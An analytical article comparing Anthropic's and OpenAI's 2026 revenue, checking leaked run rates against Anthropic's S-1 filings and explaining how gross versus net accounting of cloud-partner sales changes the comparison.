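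Anthropic's best-documented revenue figure is for 2025, $4.585 billion according to Sacra, because an S-1 has to contain audited annual accounts. Its 2026 figures come from unaudited interim accounts, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The October 26 filing covered the period through June, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter a week later.

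The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for these numbers, as the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus states. But US law lets investors sue a company, its directors and the banks selling its shares over false statements in a registration statement. No one faces that risk when a figure reaches the press through an unnamed investor.

OpenAI has no public filing. Its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion comes from audited accounts that Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Zitron is a critic who also doubted Anthropic's $30 billion run rate, so he is unlikely to have overstated OpenAI's revenue.

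OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents the company shared with its shareholders, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Dina (2026) cited in November in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

The third-quarter figure is the best documented of the three. OpenAI told investors on a November 10 call that revenue was $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported this first. Bloomberg then reported it from its own unnamed source, in a story The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the same figure in an interview that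 day, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

OpenAI's three figures are also consistent with one another, although different news outlets published them months apart. The Journal reported 18% growth in the second quarter, and the rise from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion is 17.5%. Bloomberg's source said revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, and the rise from $6.7 billion to $10 billion is 49%.

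### How accurate the leaks have been

Anthropic's leaked revenue figures can now be checked against its filings, which gives some idea of how far to trust OpenAI's leaked figures. The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, based on figures shared with investors, according to Augment. The filed number is $4.731 billion, so the leak was 1.5% too high. By August, the documents that Bloomberg saw gave the correct first-quarter figure, $4.73 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

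Mid-October reports, including Wheatley's (2026) *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. According to Rijo, the amendment put it at $16.956 billion, about 1% more. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* and the Associated Press' (2026) *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* both cited the same filing and gave the rounded figure of $17 billion.

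The leaked projection was less accurate, at about 6% too low. Before the second quarter ended, Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $10.9 billion, and it earned $11.555 billion. The figures companies give investors for a finished quarter seem to be accurate to within a percent or two. If OpenAI's third-quarter figure is as accurate as Anthropic's were, it is off by no more than about $150 million. OpenAI may be less careful than Anthropic, but its S-1 will eventually give the actual figure.

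| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.585 billion (audited, filed) | $13.07 billion (audited, leaked) | OpenAI by $8.5 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion (unaudited, filed) | $5.7 billion (leaked) | OpenAI by $1.0 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion (unaudited, filed) | $6.7 billion (leaked) | Anthropic by $4.9 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.956 billion (unaudited, filed) | about $10 billion (leaked, then given by Friar) | Anthropic by $7.0 billion |
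| First nine months of 2026 | $33.242 billion | about $22.4 billion | Anthropic by $10.8 billion |

### How Anthropic moved ahead

If the leaked $5.7 billion figure is right, OpenAI certainly led in the first quarter. Anthropic was almost $1 billion behind even though its totals are on a gross basis, which makes them larger.

Dina wrote that OpenAI's quarterly revenue first fell behind Anthropic's in the second quarter. Anthropic's run rate had passed OpenAI's in March, but OpenAI's large lead in January and most of February kept it ahead for the first quarter. OpenAI would have needed about 70% more revenue than it reported to match Anthropic from April to June.

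Measured over twelve months, Anthropic's revenue had probably not yet overtaken OpenAI's when the August headlines appeared. Anthropic's revenue was $19.7 billion in the year to June 2026. OpenAI's figure isn't public, but reported growth rates give a rough estimate. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's first-quarter revenue had tripled in a year, which puts the first quarter of 2025 at about $1.9 billion, and Bloomberg's "nearly threefold" puts the third quarter of 2025 at about $3.5 billion. If revenue in the second quarter of 2025 fell between those two, OpenAI's total for the year to June 2026 was between $20 billion and $22 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's.

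Three months later, Anthropic had also passed OpenAI in revenue over the past year. In the year to September, Anthropic's revenue was $35.3 billion and OpenAI's, by the same reasoning, was about $27 billion or $28 billion. Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI can therefore reasonably be dated to March by run rate, the second quarter by quarterly revenue, or the third quarter by revenue over the past year.

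Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan, while OpenAI's rose to 49%. The gap in dollars widened by $2 billion in the third quarter because Anthropic was growing from a larger base.

Friar attributed OpenAI's recovery mainly to its newest models and its enterprise business. Enterprise revenue doubled from the previous quarter and made up half of the total, according to 东方财富网. If "half" refers to the whole quarter, enterprise revenue rose from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and consumer revenue rose from $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Enterprise sales would then account for about 75% of OpenAI's growth. Their share of second-quarter revenue would be 37%, which fits the earlier report that they were just over 40% of revenue in June. On these figures, OpenAI was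 growing fastest in Anthropic's main market.

### Checking Anthropic's run rates

Testing the run rates month by month assumes that a company counts the same sales in its run rate as in its accounts. It also assumes that a run rate dated to the end of a month describes the whole month, so a run rate of $60 billion means $5 billion in sales that month. Because months differ in length and sales grow within each month, discrepancies of 2% or 3% mean little.

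Anthropic's second-quarter pace of $46 billion a year is close to its May run rate of $47 billion. May is a fair comparison because it is the middle month of the quarter, so April's lower sales and June's higher sales roughly cancel out.

The leaked $65 billion run rate for July implies revenue of about $5.4 billion that month. Anthropic's revenue for the whole quarter was $16.96 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for August and September, an average pace of about $69 billion a year. Because that pace was higher than July's, the leaked figure did not come from an unusually strong month that Anthropic had picked to impress investors.

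The check also works without the leaked figure. Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September. If the rate was no higher earlier in August and September, those two months brought in at most $11.8 billion. That leaves at least $5.1 billion for July, an annual rate of about $61 billion to $62 billion. The leaked $65 billion was therefore too high by 6% at most.

Anthropic's recorded revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter almost exactly fits a steady rise in its run rate. Run rates of $65 billion in July, $68 billion in August and $71 billion in September would produce $17.0 billion.

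### Checking OpenAI's run rates

OpenAI's run rates fit its quarterly revenue less well. In November it told investors that its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. If September brought in a twelfth of that, $4.2 billion, then July and August together brought in the other $5.8 billion of the quarter's revenue of about $10 billion, an average pace of $35 billion a year. Rounding makes little difference, because the two-month average stays between $34 billion and $37 billion for any September run rate from $48 billion to $51 billion and any quarterly revenue from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion.

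That is hard to reconcile with a run rate of $40 billion in July, the month Greg Brockman's growth figure referred to. If sales had run at $40 billion a year in July, they would have had to fall to a rate of $30 billion in August for the quarter to total $10 billion. OpenAI was growing quickly at the time, so its sales can't have fallen 25% in August.

OpenAI's run rate probably reached $40 billion in the middle of August, when Bloomberg published the figure, rather than in July. Friar confirmed July's 20% growth at a Goldman Sachs conference, according to a CNBC report that 杨 relayed in Chinese in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. According to an August 20 headline linked from 杨's article, Friar told staff that the run rate was already up 35% in the third quarter. If that growth had brought it to $40 billion by then, the run rate was just under $30 billion at the end of June, and July's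 20% growth would have raised it to between $35 billion and $36 billion.

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue supports this lower starting point. The $6.7 billion total equals an average of about $27 billion a year, so a run rate of just under $30 billion at the end of June requires only moderate growth within the quarter. Dating the $40 billion to July instead implies a run rate of $33 billion at the end of June, which would have required sales to stay flat through April and May and then rise by almost 40% in June.

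Friar's remark to employees on July 29 may be another clue. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI's "annualized recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter". Taken literally, the remark compares a year's sales with three months' sales, so it would be true of almost any company. Friar may have meant that OpenAI added more to its run rate in July than in the whole second quarter. That fits a June run rate of just under $30 billion, which would mean OpenAI added between $5 billion and $6 billion in the second quarter and about $6 billion in July. It doesn't fit a June run rate of $33 billion, which would mean OpenAI added $9 billion in the second quarter and $7 billion in July.

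Moving the $40 billion run rate to August removes most of the conflict with the accounts. A run rate that averaged about $35 billion in July, $41 billion in August and $50 billion in September would have produced $10.5 billion in revenue, 5% more than OpenAI reported. The first quarter shows a similar excess: OpenAI's revenue of $5.7 billion implies an average pace of about $23 billion a year, while the reported run rates were more than $25 billion for February and $24 billion for March.

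OpenAI might round its run rates up. It might also measure them over the last few days of a month, when sales are highest, or leave out credits and refunds that its accounts subtract. A 5% excess is too small to affect the comparison with Anthropic, but it means that OpenAI's $50 billion probably overstates its sales a little, while Anthropic's run rates for the same months hardly overstate its own.

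The August headlines were roughly right, despite their weak sourcing. Over the third quarter, whose midpoint was August 15, Anthropic's revenue ran at an annual rate of $68 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion, close to the two figures in the press. The headlines' one mistake was comparing a July figure for Anthropic with what was probably a mid-August figure for OpenAI. In July, the gap was closer to $30 billion than $25 billion, using each company's own way of counting revenue.

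### The fourth quarter and the full year

Quarterly accounts are slow to show changes in growth. OpenAI's third-quarter figure came out six weeks after the quarter ended, and by then its run rate had stopped growing. In mid-November, a reader with only the accounts would have concluded that OpenAI was growing slightly faster than Anthropic, although Anthropic had been growing faster for more than a month.

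The change went the other way for Anthropic. Two days after the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) guessed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's growth had slowed in the third quarter but was probably picking up again in the fourth. The $81 billion that EconoTimes reported for October supports the guess of a pickup for the first month of the fourth quarter.

If both companies' sales stayed at their latest reported pace through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion for Anthropic and $12.5 billion for OpenAI. Their totals for 2026 would be about $53 billion and $35 billion. This extrapolation ignores the fact that Anthropic's sales in early October were still below the annualized pace of $81 billion. Still, on these figures, OpenAI would finish the year ahead only if Anthropic brought in almost nothing in the fourth quarter.

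OpenAI had earned $22.4 billion in revenue by the end of September, so it needed $12.6 billion more to reach the full-year forecast of about $35 billion that Bloomberg reported in October. Three months at a flat run rate of $50 billion would bring in about that much. OpenAI could therefore fall well short of its year-end run-rate target of $70 billion and still meet its revenue forecast.

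## Gross and net accounting for sales through cloud partners

Anthropic counts the full price of Claude when customers buy it through a cloud partner (gross accounting), while OpenAI counts only its own share when Microsoft sells its models (net accounting). US accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice doesn't change how much money the companies keep. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported about 20% more revenue than it would have under net accounting.

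### A $100 sale under each method

Suppose a bank pays Amazon $100 for using an AI developer's model. Amazon keeps $16 and passes $84 to the developer.

On a gross basis, the developer records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense for Amazon's cut. On a net basis, it records $84 of revenue and no expense for the cut. Its cash rises by $84 in both cases. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, credits a similar $100 example to Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig.

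The table adds an invented cost of $40 for the computing power the bank's requests use.

| | Gross basis | Net basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's cut, as an expense | $16 | none |
| Computing cost | $40 | $40 |
| Left for the developer | $44 | $44 |

The developer's profit is $44 under either method, but its profit margin is 44% if it reports $100 of revenue and 52% if it reports $84. Anyone comparing the two companies' margins therefore has to adjust for the method too.

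The choice of method matters more when the partner takes a larger cut. If the partner keeps a fraction c of every sale, gross revenue is 1/(1 − c) times net revenue. That is 1.2 times at a cut of 16%, 1.5 times at 35% and five times at 80%. All three percentages appear in the two companies' arrangements.

### The principal and agent test

Topic 606 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 606), the part of GAAP that covers revenue from customers, determines whether a company reports a sale gross or net. This depends on who controls the product or service before the customer receives it. Control means the ability to decide how the product or service is used and to collect most of the benefit from it. A company that has control is the principal and records the full price as revenue, while a company that only arranges for someone else to supply the customer is an agent and records its fee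 or commission.

It is much harder to tell who controls an answer from an AI model than who controls goods that a shop owns. To help companies judge control, ASC 606 lists three signs that a company is the principal: it is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer was promised, it bears the risk of unsold stock or capacity, and it has discretion over the price. Meeting two of the three doesn't settle who has control.

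The standard's examples apply the test to simpler businesses. A website that earns a 10% commission when shoppers buy from outside suppliers, at prices the suppliers set, is an agent. A ticket seller is a principal if it buys seats from airlines in advance, sets its own prices and has to pay for the seats it can't resell, even though the airline flies the plane.

As in the airline example, a company can be the principal for a service that another company performs if it controls the right to the service and can direct the other company to provide it. Anthropic can therefore be the principal even when Claude runs on Amazon's computers. Who sends the bill matters little, because it isn't one of the three signs.

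The test also determines who the developer's customer is. If Amazon is an agent, the developer sells to the bank for $100 and pays Amazon $16 for its help. If Amazon is the principal, Amazon sells to the bank, and the developer's customer is Amazon, which pays it $84. The developer is then more like a wholesaler or licensor than an agent, but its revenue is the same as on a net basis because it records only what Amazon pays.

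### Why Anthropic counts the full price

Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026), a Chinese account of a confidential draft of the S-1. Those are two of the three signs of a principal in ASC 606. Anthropic also signs contracts directly with customers who buy through the cloud companies' marketplaces.

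The third sign arguably applies too. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in hosting and computing commitments that it could not cancel, so it has to pay even if customers buy less Claude than it expects. This resembles the position of the ticket seller with unsold seats, although some of the capacity is for training new models, not for serving customers.

The argument for treating the cloud companies as principals is that they own many of the computers that Claude runs on, bring in customers through their own sales teams, and collect the money. According to 金融界, the partners were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, up from 42% a year earlier.

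McKenna told Axios that the choice between gross and net accounting depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic has a weaker claim to controlling the relationship than to being responsible for delivery, because a bank that finds Claude in Amazon's catalog and pays for it on its Amazon bill may well consider itself Amazon's customer. Responsibility for delivery depends largely on contract details, such as whether Anthropic or Amazon decides how to run Claude for a customer.

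Anthropic's position is still better supported by the available evidence. An auditor signed off on its 2025 accounts, which use the gross basis. The Securities and Exchange Commission also reviews a company's accounting before an IPO, and Axios expects the commission's correspondence with Anthropic to become public. Those letters should show whether the commission's staff questioned the treatment and how Anthropic defended it.

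### What the partners sell and what they keep

Cloud partners brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Their share was 48% in the first half of 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported from the public filing. The choice between gross and net accounting made little difference to Anthropic's revenue in 2023, but by 2025 it affected almost half of its sales.

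Anthropic's sales through cloud partners came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, all through Amazon and Google. It signed its cloud agreement with Microsoft only in November of that year. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in distribution fees, or 16% of those sales. The fees were just under 8% of Anthropic's total revenue.

The 16% is already out of date. In the first half of 2026, the fees that Anthropic paid to channel partners, its term for companies that help sell its products, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). The article also gives $2.7 billion as the total, although the passage it quotes from the filing describes it as an increase. Either way, the total was between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion, because Anthropic spent only $120 million on sales, marketing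 and partnerships combined in the first half of 2025.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.585 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Share sold through cloud partners | 47% | 48% |
| Sales through cloud partners | $2.16 billion | about $7.8 billion |
| Fees to partners | about $351 million | $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion |
| Fees as a share of partner sales | 16% | about 35% |
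| Fees as a share of all revenue | 8% | about 17% |

By this calculation, the partners' cut more than doubled, from 16% to about 35% of what they sold. The 35% could be somewhat too high, because channel partners may include consultants and resellers as well as the three cloud companies. But these other partners are unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the cloud companies still took 16%, their fees would have been about $1.25 billion, leaving at least $1.4 billion for the other partners. To earn that much at the same 16%, the other partners would have needed to sell about $9 billion worth of Claude, more than all of Anthropic's revenue outside the cloud marketplaces.

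The cloud companies probably took a larger cut in 2026. Newer contracts may have set higher fees. Some partners may also receive a share of the profit on each sale instead of a share of the price, in which case their cut would rise whenever Claude became cheaper to run. For example, a partner that gets half the profit on a $100 sale receives $16 if computing costs $68, and $35 if computing costs $30.

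In September, before the S-1 was public, a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would reduce its revenue by 6% to 10%. That fits 2025, when the fees were 8% of revenue, but not the first half of 2026, when they were about 17%. The 10% figure could hold in 2026 only if the cloud companies' fees were no more than about $1.6 billion and more than $1 billion went to other channel partners. The source may have relied on the 2025 accounts, but in any case the total from the securities filing is better evidence than an unnamed person's range.

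The partners' larger cut also means that Anthropic's revenue after partner fees grew more slowly than its reported revenue. After paying its partners, the company kept about 92 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 and about 83 cents in the first half of 2026. If reported revenue had grown tenfold between two such periods, revenue after partner fees would have grown ninefold. The difference is modest compared with such fast growth, but it would matter more if the partners' cut kept rising.

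### How OpenAI counts its partners' sales

According to Futurum, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider when a customer buys OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI receives about 20 cents of each dollar of these sales and records only that amount as revenue. The 20 cents is an outside analyst's approximate figure from June 2026, so it is much less certain than the fees in Anthropic's filing.

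Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 35 cents of each dollar of sales, while Microsoft keeps about 80 cents when it sells OpenAI's models. This difference suggests that the sales are not the "economically similar transactions" Futurum called them. With a share that large, Microsoft is probably doing far more than finding customers and billing them. Most likely it also pays for the computers that run the models. That would make Microsoft the principal in the ordinary sense, selling a cloud service that contains OpenAI's technology and paying OpenAI to use it.

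If so, Anthropic and OpenAI could both be applying ASC 606 correctly, and their profits would differ much less than their recorded revenue. On a $100 sale, again with computing costs of $40, Anthropic records $100, pays its partner $35, pays $40 for computing and keeps $25. OpenAI records $20 and, if Microsoft does cover the computing, keeps all of it. Anthropic records five times as much revenue but keeps only a quarter more. The $40 is hypothetical, and if computing cost $50, OpenAI would keep more than Anthropic.

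OpenAI also pays Microsoft, and these payments are easy to confuse with the money OpenAI receives from Azure sales. In 2025, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its products) went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft were nearly half of its $34 billion in total costs. It therefore paid Microsoft more than its own revenue that year, which was $13.07 billion.

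Most of that money presumably paid for computing. Press reports have long said that OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, the same percentage that Futurum gives for Microsoft's payments to OpenAI on Azure sales. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are largely part of its cost of revenue, so it probably counts the revenue share as a cost too, rather than subtracting it from reported revenue. If so, OpenAI would record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost on a $100 ChatGPT subscription it sold directly.

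That treatment is normal, because Microsoft has no part in selling the subscription and OpenAI is the principal. "Net" therefore describes only OpenAI's sales through partners. OpenAI records most of its direct sales, including ChatGPT subscriptions, as revenue at full price, as Anthropic does with its own direct sales.

OpenAI's sales through Amazon are newer. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees that customer demand from the recent partnership with Amazon's cloud division was "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She wanted to make Amazon a large sales channel.

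It isn't clear whether OpenAI records its sales through Amazon gross or net. Mills wrote that the company records only its share of "certain partner sales", which may or may not include Amazon's. Companies apply the principal and agent test to each arrangement separately, so OpenAI could record sales through Microsoft net and sales through Amazon gross. If it did, and a customer moved $100 of spending from Azure to Amazon, OpenAI's revenue from that customer would rise from $20 to $100 even though the customer spent no more. OpenAI's reported revenue would then grow faster than its customers' spending. Its S-1 should show whether this is happening, once there is a public version.

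### The April memo and the $8 billion

Dresser's remark about Amazon comes from an internal memo on the sales team's priorities, which The Verge obtained and published in April. In the memo's best-known passage, Dresser wrote that Anthropic's "stated run rate is inflated", as quoted in *Amazon to acquire satellite company Globalstar*. She objected to accounting that made Anthropic's revenue look bigger, including "grossing up rev share with Amazon and Google", and said OpenAI had estimated the overstatement at about $8 billion. She added that OpenAI reported its own revenue share from Microsoft net.

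Anthropic had just announced a run rate of more than $30 billion. Gizmodo pointed out that subtracting $8 billion would leave $22 billion, putting Anthropic behind OpenAI's reported $24 billion. Any correction larger than about $6 billion would also have put Anthropic behind.

Outsiders could not check the $8 billion figure in April, but Anthropic's filing now allows a rough test. In 2025, partners made 47% of total sales and kept 16% of that revenue. At those rates, their cut of a $30 billion run rate would have been about $2.3 billion. At the rates for the first half of 2026, it would have been between $5.0 billion and $5.2 billion. The correct figure for early April probably lies between these estimates, because the 2026 average depends mostly on sales in the second quarter, when revenue was much higher.

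The partners would have had to keep about 56% of their sales to collect $8 billion in fees. At a 16% cut, they would have needed $50 billion of sales to collect that much, and Anthropic's entire run rate was about $30 billion. The memo's figure was therefore too high by at least half, and perhaps by a factor of three or more.

Dresser's wording partly defends the $8 billion figure, because she gave grossing up as only one example of the accounting she objected to. The figure may include other adjustments that she did not spell out in that passage. OpenAI also had to guess the terms of Anthropic's contracts, and it may have assumed that Amazon and Google took a larger cut than they did. But the figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect of gross accounting alone. Even the larger estimate from the filing leaves Anthropic at about $25 billion in early April, slightly ahead of OpenAI's $24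 billion.

Reports in June said OpenAI had made a less specific version of the complaint, telling investors and employees that the practice inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The difference between gross and net revenue was indeed in the billions. At the rates for the first half of 2026, the partners' cut of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in May was about $8 billion, the same amount Dresser had claimed when the run rate was much lower.

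Anthropic responded in June to the charge that its run rate is inflated, saying that it was following established accounting practice and that it reports gross revenue because it is the principal in these sales. If Anthropic is the principal, the full price is its revenue under GAAP, and the partners' fees are a selling expense. It could have announced a net run rate, but that would have counted less of each partner sale than its accounts do. Morningstar observed that such attacks are easy to make while private companies disclose so little about how they calculate their figures.

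### Whether either method is wrong

According to Mills, both companies comply with GAAP. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, told Axios that accounting is "more of an art than a science". McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the arguments they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

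Careful accountants can disagree about whether to report gross or net revenue, but companies aren't free to choose whichever they prefer. Axios wrote that OpenAI sees net revenue as more accurate. Under ASC 606, however, the treatment depends on who controls the service. If the facts make a company the principal, it has to report the full price, even if it thinks a smaller number would be more informative. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts appear to differ a great deal, so their different treatments may reflect different facts more than different preferences.

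According to 董, Damodaran told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable in principle if a company applies it consistently, and that giving investors as much clarity as possible matters most. His view works better for following one company over several years than for comparing two, because Anthropic and OpenAI can each be consistent and still report figures that should not be compared without an adjustment.

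Even a consistent accounting method doesn't make one company's gross revenue fully comparable over time. Anthropic appears to have used the same method throughout, but the share of its sales made through partners rose from 11% to 48% in less than three years, and the partners' cut of those sales seems to have doubled in one year. The gap between its gross revenue and the amount it keeps has therefore steadily widened.

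Anthropic is now clearer than OpenAI about its revenue. 董 reported that investors who tried to put the two companies' revenue on the same basis in early October gave up for lack of information. Later that month, Anthropic's filing disclosed the partners' share of revenue and the increase in their fees. Anyone can now subtract those fees to get a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's net revenue.

Readers can't do the same calculation for OpenAI from its revenue alone. They also need to know how much of that revenue comes from Azure and what percentage Microsoft passes on. If OpenAI reports $1 billion from Azure sales, Microsoft's customers might have paid $5 billion at a share of 20%, or $4 billion at 25%. The grossed-up figure for OpenAI that the press reported in September came from information shared with investors, according to Mills, and readers outside that group had no accounts to check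 it against.

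## Restating both companies on one basis

In July, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on both a net and a gross basis. Subtracting partners' fees lowers Anthropic's run rate from $65 billion to about $54 billion, compared with OpenAI's $40 billion. Counting partner sales in full raises OpenAI's run rate to about $56 billion, still below Anthropic's $65 billion. By the end of September, OpenAI had almost caught up on a gross basis, but not on a net basis.

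### How $70 billion became $50 billion

On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate had reached almost $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. The run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of July, and revenue from business customers had more than doubled. Mills also gave Anthropic's $65 billion figure but didn't explain that the two companies count partner sales differently. Anthropic's figure was two months old and its revenue had kept growing, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI was back in front.

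On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion. Mills gave the same figure that day and explained that the $70 billion figure had been grossed up for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic using Anthropic's method. The $20 billion difference was the part of customers' payments that partners kept, not a drop in OpenAI's sales.

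Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, put the earlier figure at $68 billion, which fits "almost $70 billion". He also wrote that the media had reported that figure two months before, but in August the press was reporting $40 billion.

Accounts differ on who calculated the higher figure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributed it to OpenAI, which had "previously indicated" $70 billion for September. Mills wrote only that it came from information shared with investors. 董, relaying Bloomberg's account, wrote that investors themselves tried to restate OpenAI's number on Anthropic's basis and got a lower estimate. The lower estimate must be a mix-up, because counting partner sales in full can only raise OpenAI's figure.

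OpenAI probably did the calculation or supplied the main number for it. Hardly anyone besides OpenAI and its partners could have known how much customers were spending on OpenAI's models through those partners. The growth rates also suggest a common source. According to Wheatley, OpenAI gave investors growth rates of 77% overall and 107% for its enterprise business along with the $50 billion figure. These match the "more than 70%" and "more than 100%" that Mills had reported with the $70 billion figure.

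Technology shares fell on the news. The Nasdaq lost 1.25% on October 8, its worst day since mid-August, and the S&P 500 lost 0.5%. Companies that sell computing power or chips to AI developers did worse: CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle 5.5% and Nvidia 2.9%. Both indexes had opened lower before the Financial Times report, so it does not account for the whole decline.

Investors had some reason to react, even though OpenAI's sales had not changed. Oracle has large contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI pays its suppliers from the money it receives, which excludes what Microsoft keeps. Anyone who took the $70 billion as OpenAI's own revenue overestimated that revenue by 40%.

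OpenAI's year-end target is also $70 billion, but it is a forecast on OpenAI's own net basis, while September's $70 billion was an estimate of current sales on a gross basis. If the target had been gross, OpenAI would have nearly met it by the end of September, and its November run rate would not have been 20% below its internal expectations. At September's ratio of gross to net, the target would be about $98 billion gross.

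### July on a net basis

To restate Anthropic's run rate on a net basis, we subtract what its partners keep. In 2025, about half of sales went through partners, which kept 16% of those sales. On those terms, the fees are 8% of total revenue, and the $65 billion run rate becomes about $60 billion.

Fees to partners rose to about 17% of all Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Deducting 17% from the $65 billion run rate leaves $54 billion. The headline of 龙's article could lead a reader to deduct 16% from all revenue instead, which gives a similar result of about $55 billion, but the 16% is a 2025 figure that applied only to sales through Amazon and Google.

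Even 17% may be too low for July, because it averages six months in which the partners' cut was probably rising. If fees were still 8% of revenue in the first quarter, they must have been 20% or 21% in the second to produce the half-year total.

| Assumption about partners' fees | Share of all revenue | Anthropic's net run rate | Lead over OpenAI's $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 terms | 8% | $60 billion | $20 billion |
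| Range given to Axios by an unnamed source | 6% to 10% | $59 billion to $61 billion | $19 billion to $21 billion |
| 16% cut applied to all revenue | 16% | $55 billion | $15 billion |
| Average for the first half of 2026 | about 17% | $54 billion | $14 billion |
| Estimate for the second quarter alone | 20% to 21% | $51 billion to $52 billion | $11 billion to $12 billion |

Axios concluded in September that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead on a net basis. It was right that Anthropic was ahead, but the October filing points to a smaller lead. The $54 billion estimate is the best of these because it uses the fees for the most recent period without guessing how they changed within it. It may be slightly too low, since some of the fees went to consultants and other partners that are not cloud companies.

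These leads are based on Anthropic's run rate at the end of July and an OpenAI figure probably from mid-August. OpenAI's run rate at the end of July was about $35 billion, so Anthropic's net lead on that date was closer to $19 billion than to $14 billion.

The combined total of $105 billion that You and Bye calculated for August adds a gross figure to a net one. The total is about $94 billion if both are net and about $121 billion if both are gross. The mismatch has less effect on their conclusion that combined sales had grown 3.5-fold in 2026, because the starting total mixed the two methods in the same way.

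### How large the fees would have to be

Anthropic's $65 billion would fall to $40 billion on a net basis only if its partners took $25 billion, or about 38% of its revenue. That is more than twice the share they took in the first half of 2026. Less than half of Anthropic's revenue comes through partners, so they would have to keep about 80% of what they sold.

The second-quarter result is firmer because it doesn't depend on a run rate. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's revenue was $11.555 billion. OpenAI's was reportedly $6.7 billion. For the two to be equal, partners would have had to take 42% of Anthropic's revenue, which means they would have kept nearly 90% of the sales they made.

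OpenAI could not have been ahead in the second quarter on a net basis, however Anthropic's fees to partners were spread over the first half. Those fees were at most about $2.8 billion for the half. Even if Anthropic had paid all of it in the second quarter, its net revenue for the quarter would have been almost $8.8 billion, about $2 billion more than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo, and OpenAI's was about $10 billion, so the break-even share was 41%. At the first-half rate of 17%, Anthropic's net revenue was about $14 billion.

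### Was OpenAI's $40 billion already net?

The net comparison assumes that OpenAI's $40 billion excluded the revenue its partners kept, but nobody explained the basis of the figure in August. Given the confusion over the $70 billion, the $40 billion may also have included that revenue. If it did, OpenAI's run rate without it was about $29 billion in mid-August.

If OpenAI's net run rate grew by 77% in the third quarter to just under $50 billion, it was about $28 billion at the end of June. Sarah Friar's reported figure of 35% growth by about August 20 would put it at about $38 billion on that date.

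That is close enough to $40 billion, given the rounding. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) also described the run rate on August 14 as about to pass $40 billion, although PYMNTS put it above that level already. A net run rate of $29 billion in mid-August would mean OpenAI had barely grown since June, which contradicts both Friar's figure and Greg Brockman's for July.

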